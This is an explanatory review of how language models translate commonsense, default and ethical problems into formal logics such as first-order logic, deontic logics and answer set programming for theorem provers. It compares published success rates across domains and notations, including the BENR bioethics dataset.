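# Which logic suits which kind of reasoning? Evaluating language models with formal logics on commonsense, default and ethical problems

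## The logics, the solvers and the scores being compared

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can reason through a problem in ordinary prose or leave the inference to a second program. To do the latter, the model translates the problem into a formal logic, and a theorem prover or constraint solver works out what follows. Systems that do this are called neuro-symbolic. They appeal to researchers because the inference follows fixed rules that anyone can check, whereas a model's prose reasoning may not support its conclusion.

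Anyone who builds such a system has to pick a formalism, meaning a formal logic together with the notation a solver accepts. The many available formalisms differ in what they can easily express. Some have obligation built in, some allow a conclusion to be withdrawn, and the most familiar one has neither feature. A formalism that helps with medical ethics might therefore be useless, or even a hindrance, on questions about birds or park benches.

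### From an English problem to a checked answer

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) divided the work into three stages, and later systems have kept this outline. First, the model translates the English sentences into formulas, a step also called autoformalization. A solver (the term here includes theorem provers) then runs on the formulas without the model's help. Finally, an interpreter turns the solver's output into an answer, so that a proof of the conclusion becomes "true" or, in the multiple-choice setting of *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), the label of one of the options. If the solver cannot run the formulas, its error message goes back to the model, which tries again until the errors stop or it runs out of attempts.

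Pan and colleagues say this design guarantees faithful reasoning as long as the translation is correct. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) identifies that translation step as the central challenge of the approach, because the formulas must preserve the meaning of the original text.

An example from Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, makes the steps concrete. Their task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise is that a man and a woman sit on a park bench with newlyweds behind them. The hypothesis is that there are people outside. An explanation, which the system is free to revise, connects the two: a man and a woman are at the park. The model translates the explanation as

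∃x ∃y ∃z (Man(x) ∧ Woman(y) ∧ Park(z) ∧ At(x, z) ∧ At(y, z)),

or in words, there are a man, a woman and a park, and both of them are at it. The hypothesis becomes ∃x (People(x) ∧ Outside(x)).

Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, checks the syntax, and the model has up to five rounds to fix missing brackets or mismatched types. The system then checks the axioms for contradictions by trying to prove "False" from them. If it succeeds, the axioms are useless, since anything follows from a contradiction. Otherwise, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool sends the theorem to several automatic provers. In the park case, they confirm the opening steps but cannot prove the last one, because no formula connects men and women with people, or parks with being outside. The system returns the failed step to the model, which rewrites the explanation to fill the gap, and the process repeats.

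Unlike fixing a bracket, filling a gap adds content, so a proof found after three rounds of gap-filling shows that the hypothesis follows from the premise plus whatever the model has added. A proof also doesn't guarantee that the formulas mean what the English meant. The park formula is about *some* man and *some* woman, who need not be the pair on the bench. If we add that men are people and that anyone at a park is outside, the hypothesis follows from the explanation without the premise.

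Some translation errors produce no error message. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a puzzle about six houses, each with its own type, occupant and so on. The model's first program ran without errors, but its solution made house 3 a loft, an apartment, a studio and a cabin at once. The program required each type to go to exactly one house but did not require each house to have exactly one type. The system relies on the model's own judgment to catch such errors. The model compares the output with the problem and then either accepts the program or rewrites it, with at most ten revisions.

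Even the solver can add noise. According to *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), a prover may return different verdicts on repeated runs of the same theory, and the paper's system takes a majority vote.

### Commonsense, default and ethical problems

Researchers sort test problems into domains, or kinds of reasoning, and score each domain separately. The park bench example is a commonsense problem: its conclusion is obvious to anyone who knows what parks are, and the task is to make that knowledge explicit. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), which tests four logics on one set of problems, uses "commonsense" more narrowly, for cases that only require recognizing that two expressions mean the same thing, such as "killing is wrong" and "one shall not kill".

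Default reasoning draws a conclusion that normally holds and withdraws it when an exception turns up. For example, we infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then drop that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. "Birds fly" does not mean that all birds fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out that it need not mean "most birds fly" either, since it could stay true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird flightless.

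Ethical problems often involve a conflict of duties. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but their child starts choking and needs to go to hospital. The promise still counts, but the duty to the child overrides it. In other cases, a consideration that would normally matter does not count at all. In one of Farjami and colleagues' problems, a patient refuses a simple life-saving treatment while severely confused by fever. A refusal is normally a reason not to treat, but this one is not, because the patient was not competent to make it. This is default reasoning about an ethical subject, so the boundary between default and ethical problems is partly a matter of labelling.

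### Obligation in first-order logic and in KD

First-order logic (FOL) is the standard logic of objects, properties, "all" and "some". It has no built-in operator for obligation. To translate "you must submit the assignment", one can let *s* stand for the act of submitting, introduce a property Must, and write Must(s). "You may submit it" becomes May(s). May(s) does not follow from Must(s), although the second English sentence seems to follow from the first, because in FOL, Must and May are unrelated properties. Suppose *s* is the only object, Must applies to it, and May applies to nothing. Then Must(s) is true and May(s) is false, so no correct proof can lead from the first to the second. The inference becomes valid only when we add the axiom ∀x (Must(x) → May(x)).

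Deontic logic has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, and KD is one of its simplest systems. O p means that p is obligatory. P p means that p is permitted, and is shorthand for ¬O¬p, which says that it is not obligatory that p be false. O is defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to each world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the first world holds in them. O p is true in a world when p holds in all the worlds acceptable relative to it, and P p is true when p holds in at least one of them.

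KD adds the requirement that every world have at least one acceptable alternative, which is enough to derive permission from obligation. If O p is true at some world, then p holds in every world acceptable from there. The requirement guarantees that there is at least one such world, so p holds in at least one acceptable world, which is what P p means. The formula O p → P p therefore holds in KD for every p and doesn't need to be added as a separate axiom. Without the requirement, a world could have no acceptable alternatives, and there O p would be true for lack of a counterexample while P p would be false.

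Farjami and colleagues call a principle of this sort logic-internal, and an axiom that someone adds by hand logic-external. The distinction is more about convenience than about what a logic can express. Their system defines KD inside Isabelle by quantifying over worlds, and the same method works in FOL, where O p becomes "for every world acceptable from this one, p holds there". FOL just lacks a short and natural way to say it. Only an experiment can show whether a language model benefits from the shorter form.

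### Violated duties and conditional obligation

KD has trouble as soon as people fail in their duties. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave the classic example in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out with its usual translation, where *g* is that Jones goes to help the neighbours and *t* that Jones tells them so:

- Jones ought to go: O g.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, Jones tells them: O(g → t).
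- If Jones does not go, Jones ought not to tell them: ¬g → O¬t.
- Jones does not go: ¬g.

The four sentences are ordinary, but the first two yield O t, the last two yield O¬t, and KD rules out holding both. Rewriting one of the conditionals can avoid the contradiction, but then one of the four sentences follows from another, although none of them does in English.

The remedy was to treat conditional obligation as a separate notion, written O(q/p) for "if p, then q is obligatory". On an early and influential reading, worlds are ranked from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Chisholm's sentences can then all be true together. The best worlds are those where Jones goes and tells, and the next best are those where he stays at home and doesn't tell, so O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g) are both true.

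DDLE, which goes back to Lennart Åqvist, is a logic of this kind. Jones is at home and O(¬t/¬g) is true, but under the best-worlds reading it does not follow unconditionally that Jones ought not to tell, because the best worlds overall are still the ones where Jones goes. DDL_CJ, from José Carmo and Andrew Jones, adds two operators to separate two senses of "ought", one for what ought ideally to happen and one for what ought to happen now that someone has broken a duty.

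Duties that conflict directly are inconsistent in KD, as when one promise makes it obligatory to meet Jones and another makes it obligatory not to. Dropping the requirement that at least one world be acceptable does not help much, because the remaining rules combine the two duties into a duty to do the impossible, from which every other duty follows. So a logic with obligation built in may still suit ethics poorly, since duties often conflict. The translation has to specify which duty gives way, or under what conditions each one holds.

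### Taking a conclusion back

All the logics so far are monotonic, meaning that a conclusion entailed by some premises is still entailed when more premises are added. This is useful in mathematics, but it makes the Tweety example awkward to handle in FOL, where both options are bad. If we write that all birds fly, then adding that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins are birds that do not fly, produces a contradiction. If we write instead that all birds *that are not penguins* fly, the premises are consistent, but "Tweety is a bird" no longer proves that Tweety flies unless we also add the premise that Tweety is not a penguin.

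Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is in the same position. An SMT solver such as Microsoft's Z3 takes a list of constraints, which may involve whole numbers, real numbers or arrays, and determines whether anything satisfies them all. To test a conclusion, one adds its negation to the list, and the conclusion follows if no solution is left. This suits puzzles very well. For example, the positions of five books on a shelf, with the blue one to the right of the yellow one, can be written as a few inequalities. But an extra constraint can never add solutions, so a conclusion that held in every solution before will still hold in every solution after.

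In a nonmonotonic logic new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Answer set programming, or ASP, is a rule language of this type, and Ishay and Lee give the standard rule, here with one fact below it:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
bird(tweety).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and `not penguin(X)` means that the program cannot derive that X is a penguin. That is weaker than deriving that X is something else. With these two lines the solver finds no way to derive `penguin(tweety)`, so the condition is met and `flies(tweety)` is among the conclusions. Now add a third line:

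```
penguin(tweety).
```

The condition fails, so the program no longer derives `flies(tweety)`. This causes no contradiction, because the program never contained the claim that all birds fly. It also does not establish that Tweety cannot fly. ASP has a second negation for stating that, and the program in *Using Answer Set Programming in an Inference-Based approach to Natural Language Semantics* uses it in an additional rule for penguins. In that program's computed result, called an answer set, the ordinary bird flies and the penguin does not. Some programs have several answer sets, each a coherent set of conclusions, and some have none.

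Formalisms match subjects less closely than these examples suggest. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) expresses obligations in ASP. DDLE's inferences are monotonic, but conditional obligation lets it handle exceptions to a limited extent. For example, "one ought to keep the lunch appointment" and "if a child is choking, one ought not to keep it" can both be true, because the best worlds overall contain no choking child.

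### What the scores count

The two papers use different rules for what counts as solved. Ishay and Lee compare each final answer with the label that the test's makers regard as correct. Farjami and colleagues count a problem as solved if, within three rounds of refinement, the pipeline produces an explanation that the prover can verify. This measures whether the pipeline can prove a given hypothesis, but not whether it would reject a hypothesis that does not follow.

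Researchers then usually boil the results down to an aggregate score, one number for the whole test. An item-weighted average counts every problem equally, so large domains dominate. A domain-weighted average first works out the success rate in each domain and then averages those rates, whatever the domains' sizes. Take an invented test with 10 commonsense and 40 ethical problems:

| Formalism | Commonsense | Ethical | Item-weighted | Domain-weighted |
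|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 70% |
| B | 4 of 10 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 55% |

On the same answers, B wins by the first average and A by the second. With either average, there is also a reversal, a domain in which the overall winner loses. Both methods are in use. Farjami and colleagues weight every item equally in their overall rates, while Ishay and Lee weight every benchmark column equally.

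There are three competing views on how to read such numbers. The first is that the logic should fit the domain, because a formalism with the right notions built in will prove more of what the domain requires. The second is that translation skill explains the differences, so a formalism's score depends on how correctly models write it. The third is that one overall score is enough, because someone building a system only needs to know which formalism solves the most problems.

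## The case for matching the logic to the domain

The case for matching the logic to the domain is that a logic can supply principles that the language model would otherwise have to add. For example, a proof that goes from "you must submit the assignment" to "you may submit it" needs a principle connecting the two. KD includes that principle. In a logic that doesn't, the model has to recognise that something is missing and write it as an axiom. The model has a limited number of attempts and can make a mistake in any of them, whereas a principle built into the logic is always available. Ethical problems repeatedly need the same few principles about duty, so a logic that contains them should do well on ethics. It should have no such advantage on problems that don't involve duty, such as one about a park bench.

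The best evidence for this view comes from a paper that Farjami and colleagues posted in January 2026 and marked as work in progress. Most neuro-symbolic systems use one logic, usually FOL, and vary the rest of the system. Farjami and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 the same 103 problems in four logics: FOL, KD, DDLE and DDL_CJ. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on newer ones, so the success rates are a poor guide to what a current system would achieve. The argument depends on the differences between domains, which may or may not hold for models two years newer.

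### One prover for four logics

If each logic ran on its own prover, a difference in scores might only mean that one prover is stronger than another. Specialised provers for deontic logics are also slow and difficult to build. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) avoid both problems with LogiKEy, a framework that defines each logic inside a more expressive one, classical higher-order logic (HOL). In HOL, "all" and "some" can range over properties and functions as well as objects, which makes it expressive enough to define the operators of other logics. A program that reasons in HOL, such as Isabelle/HOL, can then reason in those logics too, so it can serve all four logics in the comparison. FOL needs no separate definition because HOL already contains it.

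The main trick is to change what a sentence stands for. We might start by treating a sentence as simply true or false. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, let their students discover why this fails for an operator such as "knows". If "Carla knows that P" depends only on whether P is true, then as soon as Carla knows one truth, Isabelle can prove that she knows all the others. "Ought" would go the same way, and a single true obligation would make everything true obligatory. In LogiKEy a sentence is therefore a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. Obligation becomes an ordinary definition:

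O p := λw. ∀v (r w v → p v)

Here λw introduces a function of w, and r w v means that v is acceptable relative to w. This is the earlier definition of obligation in HOL's notation. Permission, P p, is again short for ¬O¬p, and a formula is valid when it returns true at every world. One more line, ∀x ∃y r x y, gives every world an acceptable alternative and turns the system into KD. The entire KD theory in Farjami and colleagues' Isabelle file is 23 lines long.

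DDLE replaces r with a ranking of worlds from better to worse. DDL_CJ is more complex, and its central part is a function, ob, that takes a set of worlds as its context and returns the propositions that are obligatory in that context. O(q/p) is true when ob returns q for the set of worlds where p is true. DDL_CJ also has an unconditional "ought" for the current situation, written O_a q. Its context is the set of worlds that are still open, and q must be false in at least one of them, so that nobody has a duty to bring about what will happen anyway.

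An embedding of this sort could misrepresent the original logic, but Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) rule this out for DDL_CJ in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*. They prove that a formula is valid in DDL_CJ exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. A similar result holds for DDLE. HOL is undecidable, so no program can settle every question in it. But a formula of a simple modal logic usually translates into a part of HOL that programs can settle, and Isabelle passes such problems to fast specialised solvers.

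LogiKEy also makes it easy to change the logic when an application exposes a fault in it, and Chisholm's case of Jones and the neighbours shows why one might want to. In the classroom exercise that Benzmüller and colleagues describe, students test the four textbook ways of writing Chisholm's sentences in KD and find that each version either contradicts itself or contains a redundant sentence. They then move to a logic of conditional obligation without leaving Isabelle. This is the most convincing case for the view that the logic matters. None of the textbook translations is right, so a model could translate Chisholm's sentences into KD as carefully as anyone has and still get the wrong result.

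### Norms inside the logic and outside it

A logic can usually express what a problem needs. The required norm is either built into the logic (logic-internal) or added as an axiom (logic-external). In Farjami and colleagues' comparison, FOL represents the external approach and the other three logics represent the internal one.

The inference from "smoking is forbidden here" to "smoking is not permitted here" has a trivial proof in KD. KD defines F p, "p is forbidden", as O¬p. "Not permitted" is ¬P p, which expands to ¬¬O¬p and so reduces to O¬p, the same formula as the premise. In FOL, the model has to add the axiom ∀x (Forbidden(x) → ¬May(x)). It needs a different axiom for a problem about obligation and permission, and a way of naming omissions for a problem about a duty *not* to do something.

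These axioms are not hard to write, but a missing one may show up only when a proof fails. Farjami and colleagues built their pipeline on the one that Quan and colleagues used for the park bench, in which the prover returns the failed step and the model revises the explanation. Farjami and colleagues allow three rounds of revision, compared with ten in the earlier pipeline. After each round the model has to translate the revised explanation, and it may introduce a new mistake while fixing an old one. If the system uses rounds on basic facts about duty, it has fewer left for whatever is specific to the problem.

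The results on problems about obligation, permission and necessity fit this account well. DeepSeek solved 21 of these 24 problems in KD, all without repairs. It solved 14 in FOL, with an average of 0.86 repair rounds each. GPT-4o solved 22 in KD and 11 in FOL, and also needed fewer repairs in KD. Over the whole dataset, DeepSeek averaged 0.43 repair rounds per solved problem in KD and 0.91 in FOL, while GPT-4o averaged 0.60 and 0.83. KD was also faster, taking about a minute per solved problem, while FOL took nearly two.

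These averages leave out the failures, so each logic's figure comes from a different set of problems. That probably makes FOL look better than it should, because it solved far fewer problems, presumably the easier ones.

### Sorting problems by pattern of inference

Farjami and colleagues wrote their own dataset, BENR, which stands for Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning. Each problem has some premises, a hypothesis and an explanation that is meant to lead from one to the other. Many datasets on ethics describe a rich situation and ask for a simple judgment. BENR is more interested in the steps of the argument, and its folders correspond to patterns of inference:

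- **Classical logic (5 problems).** Ordinary logical rules are enough to reach the hypothesis.
- **Commonsense (10).** The hypothesis follows once one sees that two expressions mean the same. Some of these problems are about facts and others about what one should do.
- **Default reasoning (17).** The argument relies on an assumption that normally holds, either about the world or about morality, such as that one should not do what is bad. Some problems instead require recognising that a fact is a reason for or against an action.
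- **Modalities (24).** These turn on the relations between obligation, permission and prohibition, or between necessity and possibility. Some involve conditional duties.
- **(Bio)ethics (47).** General principles give rise to reasons, and if the reasons conflict, the argument has to resolve the conflict.

The ethics folder has five parts. Twelve problems involve a single relevant reason, so nothing conflicts. Nine involve a conflict within one principle, as when a doctor cannot help every patient, and ten involve a conflict between principles. Three are about a reason that turns out not to count. The other thirteen form a case study of euthanasia, which Farjami and colleagues made more complicated to bring it closer to the ambiguity of real decisions. A problem about euthanasia tests whether the system can make the argument for a given verdict valid. The researchers take no position on whether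 the verdicts are morally right.

The folders group problems by pattern of inference, not by subject. For example, "Killing is wrong, so one shall not kill" is about ethics, but it belongs to the commonsense folder because the inference depends on a shared meaning. BENR can therefore show which logic suits a kind of argument, but it provides less evidence about which logic suits a subject such as medicine or law, where a single document may contain all five kinds.

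### The scores by domain

The table below gives the number of problems solved, with DeepSeek's count before the slash and GPT-4o's after it.

| Domain | FOL | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic (5) | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 3 |
| Commonsense (10) | 9 / 8 | 7 / 5 | 7 / 6 | 4 / 5 |
| Default reasoning (17) | 9 / 12 | 14 / 13 | 10 / 11 | 9 / 15 |
| Modalities (24) | 14 / 11 | 21 / 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 15 |
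| (Bio)ethics (47) | 7 / 6 | 32 / 36 | 25 / 18 | 31 / 39 |
| All (103) | 44 / 41 | 79 / 80 | 62 / 53 | 63 / 77 |
| Share solved, DeepSeek | 42.72% | 76.70% | 60.19% | 61.17% |
| Share solved, GPT-4o | 39.81% | 77.67% | 51.46% | 74.76% |

Farjami and colleagues misprint two percentages. DDLE's overall rate with DeepSeek appears as "6019.0", and KD's rate on default reasoning with GPT-4o appears as 76.74%, which is not a possible share of 17 problems. If the first is 60.19% and the second is 76.47% (13 of 17), every column adds up to its published total.

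KD has the highest overall success rate with both models, and FOL has the lowest. But on the 10 commonsense problems, FOL solves 9 with one model and 8 with the other, while KD solves 7 and 5. This meets the earlier definition of a reversal with both models. A reader who saw only the overall rates could wrongly conclude that KD is the better choice for every kind of problem.

Another study gives some support to FOL's good result on commonsense. The park bench problem comes from e-SNLI, a collection of everyday inferences with explanations that also supplied five of BENR's ten commonsense problems. Quan and colleagues ran their FOL pipeline on 100 e-SNLI problems and ended with valid explanations for 89 with GPT-4o and 95 with DeepSeek-V3. They tried no other logic, so their result shows that FOL can do well on such problems, but not whether another logic would do better.

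One possible reason for FOL's success is that it describes a sentence in more detail. In the style that both pipelines use, "a girl washed a car" becomes

∃x ∃y ∃e (Girl(x) ∧ Car(y) ∧ Washed(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)),

where e is the event of washing, the agent is whoever does it and the patient is the thing that gets washed. A later sentence about the girl can pick up Girl(x). The KD prompts tell the model to use one letter for a whole action, so that "you must stop the car" becomes O p, and p has no parts for another sentence to pick up. That is a difference in how the experimenters set up the two logics as well as a difference between the logics, and it complicates any conclusion about which of the two mattered.

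On ethics, the gap is reversed and much larger. FOL solves 7 of the 47 problems with DeepSeek and 6 with GPT-4o, while KD solves 32 and 36. Ethics accounts for most of KD's overall lead, with 25 of the 35 extra problems it solves with DeepSeek and 30 of the net 39 with GPT-4o.

The models left 40 or more ethical problems unsolved with FOL, and its syntax error rates, 3.9% with DeepSeek and 2.9% with GPT-4o, are far too low to account for this. The two logics of conditional obligation had higher error rates, 16.5% and 12.6% respectively for DDLE and 19.4% and 5.8% for DDL_CJ, yet the models solved several times as many ethical problems with each of them as with FOL. This is the paper's strongest evidence for matching the logic to the domain, although a formula that Isabelle can parse may still be a bad translation.

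Farjami and colleagues also claim that KD, DDLE and DDL_CJ are superior to FOL on default reasoning, but the results only partly support this. KD beats FOL with both models, by 14 problems to 9 with DeepSeek and by 13 to 12 with GPT-4o. DDL_CJ beats FOL by 15 to 12 with GPT-4o but ties with it at 9 with DeepSeek. DDLE is one problem ahead of FOL with DeepSeek and one behind with GPT-4o. The folder has only 17 problems, and three of these six comparisons differ by a single problem while a fourth is a tie. It is also not obvious that the view that the logic should match the domain predicts any advantage here, because all four logics are monotonic and none was designed for defaults. Deontic operators might help with the moral problems in the folder, but there is no reason to expect them to help with the problems about birds.

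The ranking of the deontic logics also reverses between domains. With GPT-4o, KD solves more problems than DDL_CJ overall (80 to 77), but DDL_CJ leads on default reasoning (15 to 13) and ethics (39 to 36). KD makes up the difference on modalities (22 to 15). Advice to use a deontic logic for ethics is therefore not quite specific enough. The order on ethics also depends on the model, since KD leads by 32 to 31 with DeepSeek.

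DDLE's weaker results on modalities plausibly come from the logic itself. Some problems in that folder require factual detachment, the step from "if p, then q is obligatory" and "p" to "q is obligatory". KD allows this step when the obligation is written as an ordinary conditional, p → O q. DDLE, as Jones's case showed, does not allow it for O(q/p). DDLE does allow deontic detachment, which the folder also tests: if p is obligatory and q is obligatory given p, then q is obligatory. The best worlds are then all p-worlds, so they are also the best p-worlds, and q holds in them. If the fit between logic and problem matters, DDLE should do worse on problems that need factual detachment than on those that need deontic detachment. Testing this would require separate scores for the two kinds, but the published figures cover the folder as a whole.

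Choosing the best logic for each domain gives a total of 88 problems with GPT-4o, against 80 for KD alone, and 81 against 79 with DeepSeek. These totals tend to overstate the gain, because the best logic was chosen after the scores were known. With only ten commonsense problems, a lead of two or three could also be luck.

### The feverish patient in four logics

Scores alone do not show how a logic helps, so Farjami and colleagues follow one problem through all four logics with GPT-4o. Its premises are that a feverish patient refuses life-saving treatment, that you should respect people's autonomy, and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment.

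The original explanation starts with two reasons. The refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, given the importance of autonomy, and saving the patient's life is a reason to treat, given the importance of wellbeing. But the patient was not competent, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision. The reason against treatment therefore no longer applies, and the reason for it remains. Researchers who study argumentation call this an undercut, because the fever stops the refusal from counting as a reason rather than outweighing it.

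The argument looks complete to a human reader, but a prover cannot derive "you ought to treat" from "this is a reason to treat" alone, and none of the four logics has an operator for reasons.

In FOL the model made "is a reason for" a predicate, which by itself has no connection with obligation. When the proof failed, the model added an exception to the explanation, so that the refusal would be a reason not to treat unless the patient lacked competence. The exception is sensible, but it still doesn't connect reasons with obligation.

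KD can express the verdict as O t, where O is the obligation operator and t stands for giving the treatment. The model used the same operator for the general duty to respect autonomy. But it turned "the benefit is a reason to treat" into a single letter, which is no more connected to O t than the FOL predicate was. Its repair did try to supply the connection, by adding that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut. The explanation establishes that this reason is undercut, but it never calls the benefit the primary consideration, which may be why the proof still failed.

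In DDLE, the model started more promisingly by writing the reason for treatment as a conditional duty, O(t/b), where b stands for the life-saving benefit. During the repairs, however, it replaced this formula with a single letter, as in KD. The sentence it added was that the refusal is not a valid reason if it is not autonomous. Even the original formula would not have been enough, because DDLE does not let us conclude O t from O(t/b) and b, since the patient may not be ill in the best worlds of all.

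Only DDL_CJ led to a valid explanation. The model wrote both reasons as conditional duties and kept them in that form. After the first failure it added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. It translated this as O(t/n), where n means that the refusal is not autonomous. What remained was the step from a conditional duty to an actual one, and DDL_CJ has a rule for it. Gabbay and Schlechta (2010), in *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations*, list the rule among the logic's axioms. Applied to the patient, it runs as follows:

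- The treatment is obligatory given that the refusal is not autonomous: O(t/n).
- It is settled that the refusal is not autonomous, so n holds in every world still open.
- Treating and not treating are both still possible.
- Therefore the treatment is actually obligatory: O_a t.

Farjami and colleagues conclude that DDL_CJ succeeded because it kept the reasons connected to the verdict. The reasons and the verdict use the same family of operators, so the logic's theorems can supply some of the steps that the model would otherwise have to write out itself. The researchers also note that the model used DDL_CJ for something its designers did not have in mind.

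This is a good account of what happened, but it doesn't show that the other logics couldn't have done the same. The sentence that made the proof work could be written in KD as n → O t. The explanation already supplies n, so O t follows in one step. FOL could do the same with a predicate for obligation. DDL_CJ may have encouraged the model to write a useful sentence, because "given this, do that" is natural to write in its notation. That would still be a benefit of the logic, and it might be all that matters to someone building a system. But this is a weaker claim than that only DDL_CJ can express the argument, and it rests on one model's attempts at one problem.

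It is also doubtful that DDL_CJ captured the undercut at all. Kjos-Hanssen (2016), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, points out that a duty can go unfulfilled either because somebody violated it or because it was a duty only in normal circumstances. Carmo and Jones designed their logic for violations. One of its rules carries a conditional duty over to more specific conditions, as long as the duty can still be fulfilled there. If a refusal makes it obligatory not to treat, then a refusal *by a feverish patient* does too. The new sentence therefore adds a duty to treat without cancelling the old duty not to, and the pipeline counts the problem as solved because the prover can derive the target duty.

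DDLE has no such rule. A refusal can make it obligatory not to treat the patient, while a feverish refusal makes it obligatory to treat, because the patient is competent in the best worlds with a refusal. Benzmüller and colleagues highlight this ability to allow exceptions as a notable feature of Åqvist's logic. In theory, then, DDLE is better suited to reasons that stop counting in exceptional cases. But it failed on the feverish patient, and it solved 25 and 18 problems in the ethics folder, compared with 31 and 39 for DDL_CJ. This is an awkward result for the view that the logic should fit the domain, unless ethical problems mostly require a way to derive actual duties from conditional ones.

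DDL_CJ may even make obligations too easy to prove. Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, shows that one of the conditions on the function ob conflicts with the others. The 2018 embedding in HOL includes the condition in question, which keeps a duty in force in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it. Suppose that Jones ought to go and help the neighbours, and consider the possibility that he stays at home and sings:

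1. Set aside the worlds where Jones stays at home and sings. Going is still possible in the rest, so it is still obligatory there.
2. Bring those worlds back. A second condition now makes it obligatory that Jones either goes or stays at home and sings.
3. Look only at the worlds where Jones stays at home. He can still fulfil the duty from step 2 by singing, so it remains in force.
4. In those worlds, fulfilling it amounts to singing. So if Jones stays at home, he ought to sing.

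The same steps prove that if he stays at home, he ought *not* to sing. Once somebody has broken a duty, anything they might do instead becomes obligatory. This may not have affected many of the BENR problems, since it happens only when a duty is broken and most of the ethics folder is about conflicting reasons. But BENR checks only whether the prover can reach the stated verdict, so it would not penalize a logic that proves both an obligation and its opposite.

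## The case that translation decides the result

A solver works on whatever formulas the model gives it, so a formalism can score badly because the model writes it poorly, even when its logic suits the problem. Perhaps FOL does badly on ethics because its formulas get long and are easy to get wrong, and KD does well because its formulas are short.

If the scores depend on translation, the ranking of formalisms on a given set of problems should vary from model to model, and changing the notation without changing the logic should affect the scores. Neither should happen if the scores depend on how well a logic fits the domain.

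### The same logic in two notations

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, tested four formalisms on seven models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. Two are rule languages, ASP and Pyke, a Python system for if-then rules. The other two are FOL in different notations. One uses textbook symbols, as in ∀x (Cat(x) → Animal(x)), and the other uses the notation of NLTK, a Python library, where the same formula is `all x. (cat(x) -> animal(x))`. A small program converts the first notation into the second, and Prover9 handles both.

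The main results come from ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two collections of computer-generated puzzles. In a typical ProntoQA puzzle, Wren is a tumpus, each tumpus is a wumpus and no wumpus is metallic, and the question is whether Wren is metallic. All four formalisms can express a chain of rules like this one. Averaged over models, prompts and both collections, textbook FOL reached 65% accuracy, NLTK 60%, ASP 54% and Pyke 46%.

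Beiser and colleagues report overall accuracy as the product of two rates. The execution rate is the share of translations that the solver can run, and the execution accuracy is the share of those that give the right answer. Both rates measure translation, even though people often say "reasoning error" when a program runs but gives a wrong answer. In that case the solver has still followed its rules, so the fault is in the formulas unless the puzzle's label is wrong.

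The syntax errors differed by formalism. In Pyke, models left out line breaks. In FOL, they misplaced parentheses or gave the same predicate one argument in one place and two in another. In ASP, they combined the two negations, `not` and `-`, into `-not p1(wren)`, which is not legal. The second negation is part of what makes ASP expressive, so a feature that improves a logic's fit can also make it harder to write.

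The ranking of the formalisms changed with the model. Llama-8B averaged 55% in NLTK and 7% in ASP, whereas with DeepSeek-R1, ASP had the highest average, at 89%. Results differed even between the two notations for FOL. DeepSeek-8B averaged 33% with textbook symbols and never got above 29% in NLTK, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 77% with textbook symbols and 84% in NLTK. Beiser and colleagues warn that many of these differences are within the margin of error, and on GPT-4o-mini the two notations are practically tied. They suspect that the differences reflect how much of each formalism was in the models' training data, but they did not test this.

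### Changing only the names and comments

An earlier paper goes further, because it varies the translation while keeping the formalism fixed. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, gave GPT-4o-mini one worked example of a translation and changed how that example looked. In the barest version, the predicates had names such as p1 and p2. The next version used ordinary names such as wumpus, another also marked the formulas as program code, and the last added comments that repeated the English. The accuracies on ProntoQA were as follows:

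| Worked example | ASP | Pyke |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered names | 42.4% | 41.6% |
| Ordinary names | 70.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary names, marked as code | 81.2% | 93.8% |
| The same, with comments | 95.6% | 91.0% |

Names and comments don't affect what a solver computes, yet changing them changed ASP's accuracy by 53 points. The largest gap between ASP and Pyke in any row is under 13 points, and which of the two is more accurate changes twice. Anyone who tested only the third version would have concluded that Pyke suits these puzzles better.

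Most of the failures with numbered names came from programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. In ASP, 86% of the programs with numbered names ran, but only 49% of those gave the right answer, on puzzles where guessing gets 50%. On ProofWriter, the numbered version had the highest execution rate of the four ASP versions, at 95%, but the lowest overall accuracy.

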